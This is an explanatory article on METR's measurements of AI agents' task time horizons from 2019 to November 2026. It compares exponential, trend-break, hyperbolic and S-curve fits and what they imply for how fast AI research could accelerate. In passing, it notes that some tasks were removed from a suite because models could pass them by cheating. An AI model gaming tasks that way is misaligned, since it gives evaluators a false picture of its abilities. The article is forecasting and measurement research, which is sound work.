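# Exponential versus superexponential growth in AI agent task horizons as a signal of takeoff speed

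## What a time horizon is, and what the two growth shapes mean

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and act in many steps. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. The longest horizon of any available agent has doubled every few months since 2019. Researchers disagree about whether this growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time (perhaps after a single shift to a faster pace), or superexponential, with doubling times that keep getting shorter. The answer affects forecasts of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

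### Timing people, then testing agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and older benchmarks could not show growth over so many years. New models fail most of the tasks at first, but a few years later the best models solve nearly all of them, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between those models. This is called saturation. Every model from 2019 would score zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts old and new models on one scale by using the time a person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty.

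The suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were single steps, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes 8 hours. A program scored every task.

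Most of these times come from human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people. METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid them bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which averages the times on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that failed attempts are excluded because they don't reveal much about how hard a task was. People fail because METR matched them to the wrong specialism, because they get bored, or because the pay scheme makes it worthwhile to give up and try another task. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated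 the length instead of using a baseline.

The agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the threshold for success is human performance. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to the results of each agent:

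p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, p is the agent's probability of completing it, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

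For o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, Kwa and colleagues obtained an h of about 39 minutes. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Across models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five would put o1's 80% horizon near 8 minutes and its β near 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve would then predict success in about 96% of runs on one-minute tasks and 10% of runs on eight-hour tasks. o1 averaged 7% on the seven research-engineering tasks that METR rates at eight hours. Because the curve is symmetrical, it would also put o1's 20% horizon at five times its 50% horizon, or a little over three hours. This symmetry comes from the formula rather than from o1's results. One of the paper's main authors explained in a January 2026 note for METR that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately.

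The method borrows from item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of human time, and estimates only the model's ability. The result is therefore in minutes or hours rather than an abstract score, and testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones. However, the method relies heavily on human time as a stand-in for how difficult a task is for a machine. It was a fairly good stand-in on the 2025 suite, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates.

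### What the number measures

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. Spending a week on a task that takes a person ten minutes would not raise an agent's horizon. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer would write in stages.

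A model with a 50% chance of success overall can have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The skilled person in the definition is also new to the job. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's own maintainers and outside contractors took to fix a few real issues in METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success on these issues fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers', so a two-hour horizon is best understood as two hours of work by a contractor who has never seen the project.

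Task length is a debatable measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, though the second is in some sense harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise. Other benchmarks already test specialist knowledge, and some models did brilliantly by that standard while still struggling with errands such as booking a flight. Task length is supposed to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein called this speculative. METR would therefore count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair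 exposes the next fault.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step turns a set of horizons into a trend. METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line by least squares:

log₂ H = a + b × (release date)

With logarithms to base 2, the slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1/b. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

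Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, and a suite with many easy ones will inflate every model's horizon. If it inflates them all by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same.

The slope also matters far more to a forecast than the starting horizon. Their illustration starts with o1 at 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A working month, which they put at 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's measured horizon was twice the true value, reaching a month takes one more doubling, which delays the date by 0.6 years. The delay is 4.8 years if the doubling time is twice as long as estimated.

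### Steady, broken and shortening doubling times

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time d. If the horizon is H₀ at the start, then after a time t it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope 1/d, so fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth. Even a constant doubling time can mean very rapid change. If d is seven months, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a d of 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth in a year.

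A trend break is a single change from one constant doubling time to another. On a logarithmic scale, it looks like two straight lines meeting at a corner. In September 2025, Rein told AXRP that his guess, held with very low confidence, was that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four in 2024 and that growth was "still just exponential". The research group Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. After a trend break, a forecaster can keep the same method and change only the value of d.

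Superexponential growth allows no such repair, because d never settles. Take a case in which each doubling needs 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d, the second takes 0.9d, the third 0.81d, and so on. The first n doublings together take

T(n) = d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = d(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

The short form comes from multiplying the sum by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original. Every term cancels except the first and the last, which leaves 0.1 × T(n) = d(1 − 0.9^n). As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so T(n) approaches 10d without passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 10d. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

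| Doublings | Growth in horizon | Months needed, constant 3.6-month doubling | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 18.0 | 14.7 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 72.0 | 31.6 |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 108.0 | 34.5 |

After one year, the horizon has grown about 10-fold under the constant doubling time and about 14-fold under the shortening one. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty of a single measurement, since the error bars on METR's horizons have historically reached a factor of about two in each direction, according to its January 2026 note. After two years, the horizon has grown roughly 100-fold in the first case and 1,400-fold in the second.

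Solving T(n) = t for n gives the horizon in the 10% case as a function of time:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − t/(10d))^(−6.6)

The exponent is ln 2 divided by ln 0.9, rounded. The bracket falls to zero at t = 10d, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite at that point. This kind of growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is called hyperbolic. Other superexponential curves never reach infinity. For example, successive doublings could take d, d/2, d/3, d/4 and so on, and their total duration would still grow without limit. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, behaves similarly. Shortening doubling times therefore do not by themselves imply that the horizon will ever become infinite.

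Where there is an end date, it depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If the first doubling takes time d and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction s, the horizon reaches infinity after d/s. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, that takes 72 months at 5%, 36 months at 10% and 18 months at 20%. Yet the first three doublings take 10.3 months at 5% and 9.8 months at 10%, a difference of about two weeks. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI succeeds at the stated rate on tasks of any length, which Kwa and colleagues distinguish from being able to do anything.

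### Why the shape became a signal of takeoff speed

The horizon curve bears on takeoff because METR's tasks resemble the work of people who build AI systems. Rein told AXRP that the danger that most concerns METR is a rapid acceleration that begins when AI systems do most of the labour of AI research. Each generation of systems would then help to produce the next one sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models such automation compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. This feedback should make horizons double faster and faster, so a bend in the curve could be an early sign of a fast takeoff, while a line that stayed straight would suggest a more gradual one. The difference in warning time is large. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year takes about eight doublings. At a constant 3.6 months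 per doubling, every eight doublings take 29 months. In the 10% case, the first eight take 20 months and the next eight take less than nine. The shape of the curve is only a loose guide to takeoff, however, because research also needs computing power and data. Rein allowed that a shortage of either could hold progress back even if the supply of AI researchers grew by several orders of magnitude.

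## The measured record from 2019 to November 2026

METR has measured time horizons on three task suites: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). Each suite gives a slightly different growth rate, even for the same models over the same years. This makes it harder to tell whether doubling times are getting shorter, because switching suites can itself change the measured rate.

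### 2019 to early 2025 on the first suite

The 170 tasks of TH1 came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven eight-hour research-engineering tasks. The other 66 were "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023. METR based the task lengths on more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the atomic actions but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

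The early part of the record therefore relies on the shortest tasks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. GPT-3 reached 9 seconds in 2020 and GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds in 2022. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted the results at the originals' release dates.

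OpenAI's o3, the last model in the series, reached a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, some 3,300 times GPT-2's. On the line fitted to the frontier models, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers calculated this interval by refitting the line 10,000 times, each time to task families, tasks and runs drawn at random from their data, with repeats. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

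Transcripts of failed runs give some idea of how the models changed. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 most often failed by repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of 31 failures. For o1, from December 2024, this accounted for only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

Growth in this first record already sped up slightly toward the end. o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a model at least that far above it would appear about six times in a thousand if the old trend still held. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the rate for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models. When they refitted the trend without the atomic actions, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster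 than growth since 2019. They considered this broadly consistent with the long-run trend, which was reasonable with so few models, but like the other two results, it suggests faster recent growth.

### The revised suite of January 2026

For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups the tasks into about 80 families of similar problems, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human baselines for only 5 of these 31 and used estimates for the rest.

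METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The table shows estimates for some of the main models, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Release | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
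| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
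| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |

The 94 minutes for o3 on TH1 comes from METR's January 2026 list. The revised paper reports 110 minutes, but the difference is much smaller than the width of the interval. The additional long tasks helped most at the top of the range. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

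The new suite also made the trend steeper. Estimates for older models fell, by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, while those for recent models rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that explains little of the shift, because the three models it ran on the new tasks under both systems got nearly identical results (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example). METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

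The next table gives the doubling time by suite and by the first year in the fit. The last column expresses the TH1.1 doubling time as growth per year.

| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

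The agreement in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because METR had no TH1.1 readings for the three oldest models and used their TH1 readings instead, which anchor the long trend line. This mixed set also fits a straight line slightly less well than the TH1 readings did. In the second row, the TH1 interval overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period, so the faster pace since 2023 could be chance. The TH1.1 interval barely avoids overlapping with the whole-period interval. METR notes that the TH1.1 doubling time falls within the TH1 interval, but this is weak evidence that changing the suite made little difference, because the interval shows the range of results an entirely new set of tasks might give, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

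### Why shorter windows give shorter doubling times

In both columns, the doubling time falls as the window shortens. Superexponential growth produces this pattern because later doublings are faster, and a shorter window contains only the later ones. A trend break also produces it, because a window that starts before the break averages the slow period with the fast one, and a later start leaves out more of the slow period.

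Two invented histories show how alike the results can be. Suppose METR had tested evenly spaced models from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025. In the first history, the horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months after that. In the second there is no break, and the doubling time shrinks smoothly by about a fifth each year, from 14 months at the start of 2019 to just under 3 months at the end of 2025. Fitting straight lines to the logarithm of the horizon gives these doubling times:

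| Start of window | Trend break in 2024 | Steadily shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 178 days | 178 days |
| 2023 | 122 days | 118 days |
| 2024 | 106 days | 106 days |

METR's readings are too noisy to distinguish a doubling time of 122 days from one of 118, but the two histories diverge in 2026. The doubling time stays at about 106 days throughout the year if there was a trend break, but falls to about 67 days by the end of the year if it has been shortening steadily. The 2026 readings were therefore unusually valuable for telling the two histories apart, but the suite ran out of hard tasks that year.

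### The readings of early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in the regularization (a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes), which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the next best model in the comparison in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, had a horizon of about 5.9 hours.

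The central estimates rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, which would imply a doubling time of about 65 days. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data are compatible with anything from no growth between the two models to a twelvefold jump.

The interval is so wide because few long tasks remained that were difficult for the model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still thought the result showed that progress was faster than expected. METR announced the enlarged suite in January, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February,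 describes the suite as already "nearly saturated".

Horizons are shorter and have grown more slowly at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In February, METR gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of the 14.5 hours then published for 50%. In the original study, models' 50% horizons were four to six times their 80% horizons. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon on TH1.1 doubled about every 160 days and the 50% horizon about every 135. Part of the recent speed-up at 50% therefore reflects models that sometimes complete very long tasks but still fail fairly often at much shorter ones.

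METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On May 8 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert lists at 16 hours or more. The same day, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The two invented histories would have begun to separate in that range. The best horizon in November 2025 was 5.3 hours, and at a doubling time of 106 days it would reach 16 hours in under six months.

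### The third suite and the 3.6-month doubling time

METR published its next measurements on November 20, 2026, using TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The headline horizons cover tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days).

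News coverage rounded the 27-hour horizon, about three and a half working days, up to a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The new measurement can also be compared with two forecasts by Cotra. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. The 27 hours measured in November is close to the first forecast and far below the second.

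The TH2 tasks are harder than those in TH1.1, so a best horizon of 27 hours on TH2 in November 2026 does not show that Cotra was right the first time. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months throughout the year, they grew about tenfold, which would put the best TH2 horizon in November 2025 at about 2.7 hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1 at that date. An hour on TH2 would therefore equal roughly two hours on TH1.1, and 27 hours on TH2 would correspond to about 54 on TH1.1. That would be more than twice the January median, though still well short of 100 hours.

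The same shift of scale makes a trend drawn from a TH1.1 reading to a TH2 reading unreliable. The measured horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November, little more than one doubling in nine months. This apparent sharp slowdown may not be real, since the change of suite and the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate are both large enough to produce it.

### Whether the doubling time has kept shortening since 2024

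The doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on TH1, 89 on TH1.1 and 110 on TH2, so the newest figure gives no sign of further shortening. The rise from 89 to 110 is not good evidence of a slowdown either, because switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the figure by 20 days with almost no new models. Errors in the human times seem to matter less than the choice of suite. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

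The measured doubling time of 110 days doesn't clearly distinguish between the two invented histories, and which one it fits better depends on the models included in the fit. With both histories continued to November 2026, a fit that starts in 2023 gives a doubling time of 116 days for the trend-break history and 106 days for the steadily shortening one, so 110 days falls about midway between them. A fit that starts in 2024 gives 106 and 95 days, which puts 110 days somewhat closer to the trend break. Only a fit confined to the models of 2026 would separate the two histories clearly, because the doubling time in the steadily shortening history averages about 76 days in that year.

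Comparisons within a single suite avoid the problem of scale but rely on a few models. On TH1.1, the horizon grew twelvefold between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, from 5 minutes to an hour. It grew twelvefold again between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first increase took nine and a half months, or 80 days per doubling, and the second took eleven and a half months, or 97 days per doubling. These figures do not suggest that the doubling time shortened, but they cannot rule it out, because the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time of 57 to 144 days in the second period.

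By contrast, growth appeared to be getting steadily faster while TH1 was the only suite. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's estimate of the doubling time on TH1 also fell, from 143 days for 2024 models to 109 days once the fit included 2025 models.

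However, the staircase depends heavily on the time horizon used for the start of 2024. The horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, a doubling time of about 180 days, which is close to ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2024. TH1.1 later lowered that GPT-4 reading to 3.6 minutes. If o1's reading did not change, the doubling time for 2024 drops to about 115 days, and the doubling time from o1 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is about 117 days. On these numbers, the speed-up happened before or during 2024, and the pace in 2025 was about the same as in 2024.

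Readers of TH1.1 were already estimating a similar pace at the start of 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* described growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer be scaled up so quickly. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also equals tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared in the measurements by November 2026.

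## Which growth curve fits the data best

No single curve clearly fits METR's data best. The comparisons rule out growth by a fixed number of minutes per year, and the most careful ones show that progress sped up around 2024. They can't show whether the doubling time dropped once or keeps shortening, because the two curves differ by less than the measurement error over the years measured so far.

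### Linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits

Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the task horizons of the 12 frontier models released from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential curve fitted far better than the other two. It accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96) in every version of the data and method they used.

The simplest hyperbola fits poorly because it makes the horizon inversely proportional to the time left before the horizon becomes infinite. From GPT-2 to o3 the horizon grew about 3,300-fold in 6.2 years, so the time left would have had to shrink 3,300-fold too, which would have put the infinite horizon less than a day after o3's release. Hyperbolas that raise the time left to a higher power are much gentler. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the power is 6.6. The simplest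 hyperbola's poor fit is weak evidence against these gentler curves.

A high R² for an exponential fit doesn't rule out superexponential growth. If the doubling time shrank by about a fifth every year, growth would be superexponential throughout, but a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the task horizon from February 2019 to April 2025 would still have an R² of about 0.97.

Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit more flexible curves because, with only 12 data points, these would probably overfit, following the noise in the data and predicting badly. They left to future work a formal test of whether the slope changed in 2024. A double exponential can always fit at least as well as an exponential, because it becomes one when its extra parameter is small. An S-curve, which rises and then levels off, also looks exponential in its early part. METR notes on its website that with only the left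 side of an S-curve to go on, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Which curve fits better can also depend on the scale used to measure errors. After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, the LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* favored the hyperbola. Its author later added a notice that a reader, gjm, had found a big error. The post had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, but compared both curves by their errors on the horizons. An error of 10% is a few seconds for an early model and many minutes for GPT-5, so the total error depends mostly on how well a curve matches the last few models. The post's total error was 1.29 for the exponential and 0.21 for the hyperbola. The exponential's total error fell to 0.11 when it was also fitted to the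 horizons themselves. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and starts to level off, was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

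The S-curve from Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But the S-curve was fitted to minimise this error, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a refutation of it.

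Newer measurements contradict this S-curve. A curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the best horizon on TH1 was about two hours, implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on that suite in November 2025, though with a wide interval, and the best horizon a year later was 27 hours on harder tasks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

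H = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b(t) is the ability of the underlying language model at release date t, and r(t) is the quality of its reasoning, which is set to zero for models not trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. When both components follow S-curves, the fitted inflection points are November 2024 for b(t) and June 2026 for r(t). On this account, scaling up language models drove the early growth, reasoning took over as the gains from scaling ran out, and another breakthrough of similar size would be needed to avoid a plateau.

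They support the idea with a theorem about a product of several S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time another component passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. But the theorem doesn't explain the 2024 speed-up. The logarithm of an S-curve always bends downward, so the logarithm of a product of S-curves does too, and doubling times can only lengthen. The fitted model allows for the speed-up by adding a separate term for reasoning that switches on in late 2024.

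The two-component model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. Task horizons have since grown faster than either projected. At the original seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 2.3-hour horizon would have become about 11 hours by November 2026, less than half of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report. Growth could still plateau later, at a much higher level, and METR's argument about the left side of an S-curve implies that earlier measurements would show little sign of it.

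### Four shapes in one Bayesian model

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the estimates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, does both at once with a Bayesian form of item response theory. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random deviation because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. An AI model's ability follows a smooth curve over release dates, also with a random deviation. The post tries four shapes for that curve, keeping the rest of the statistical model the same, and fits each to the TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

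| Shape of ability over time | Parameters | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law (slowing or superexponential) | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
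| Saturating (levels off) | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The four versions predict the existing results about equally well. Their leave-one-out prediction scores differed by at most about six points. Each score is the sum, over the whole dataset, of the log probability a version gives to each result when that result is left out of the fit. The average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes was also nearly identical for all four.

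The straight line and the quadratic predict dates 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. The saturating curve levels off before reaching either horizon. Because the data do little to distinguish these curves, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a spread of dates considered plausible before seeing the data, and narrows or shifts it to fit the evidence. METR's results hardly changed the prior, and they neither supported nor excluded any of the dates in it.

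The power law can bend either way, and fitting it to the data gave some evidence of superexponential growth. The doubling time under the straight-line fit was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The author points out that all of these intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's 2025 paper, replied that the analysis left out the older models. METR has data back to GPT-2, and Kwa expected some of the four shapes to fit the early years badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best.

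The author then refitted all four shapes to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data, which brought their scores closer together, to within about three points. But the models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) put a visible kink in the trend. None of the four shapes has a kink, and a single smooth curve fits one poorly. The author had earlier remarked that a line with a breakpoint around o1 seemed to fit METR's original graph better than a plain line, but didn't fit one because the programs take so long to run. The refit therefore shows that smooth curves are hard to tell apart, but it doesn't test the most obvious alternative, a trend break.

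Other replies concerned the 80% horizon, which the post put about ten times lower than METR does. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR disputed the size of this gap, and the statistician's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters little for the shape of growth, because the post's figures lower every model's horizon without changing the trend. Using them delays the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months under the straight line and 11 months under the quadratic.

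However, defining the horizon differently can change which curve fits best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares a model's success rate at each task length with that of METR's human participants, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* cites a comparison using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The comparison favours a hyperbola for this human-relative horizon and an exponential for METR's own. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Without better data on how often people succeed, the hyperbola's advantage could be due to participants giving up.

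### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI ran the most systematic comparison in April 2026, and it judged curves by how well they predicted models they had not yet seen. It used four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

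Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed an abrupt change, either through a line with at most one breakpoint or through separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The other five were smooth curves that bend upward, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola. For METR's horizons, which are on a log scale, an upward bend means superexponential growth.

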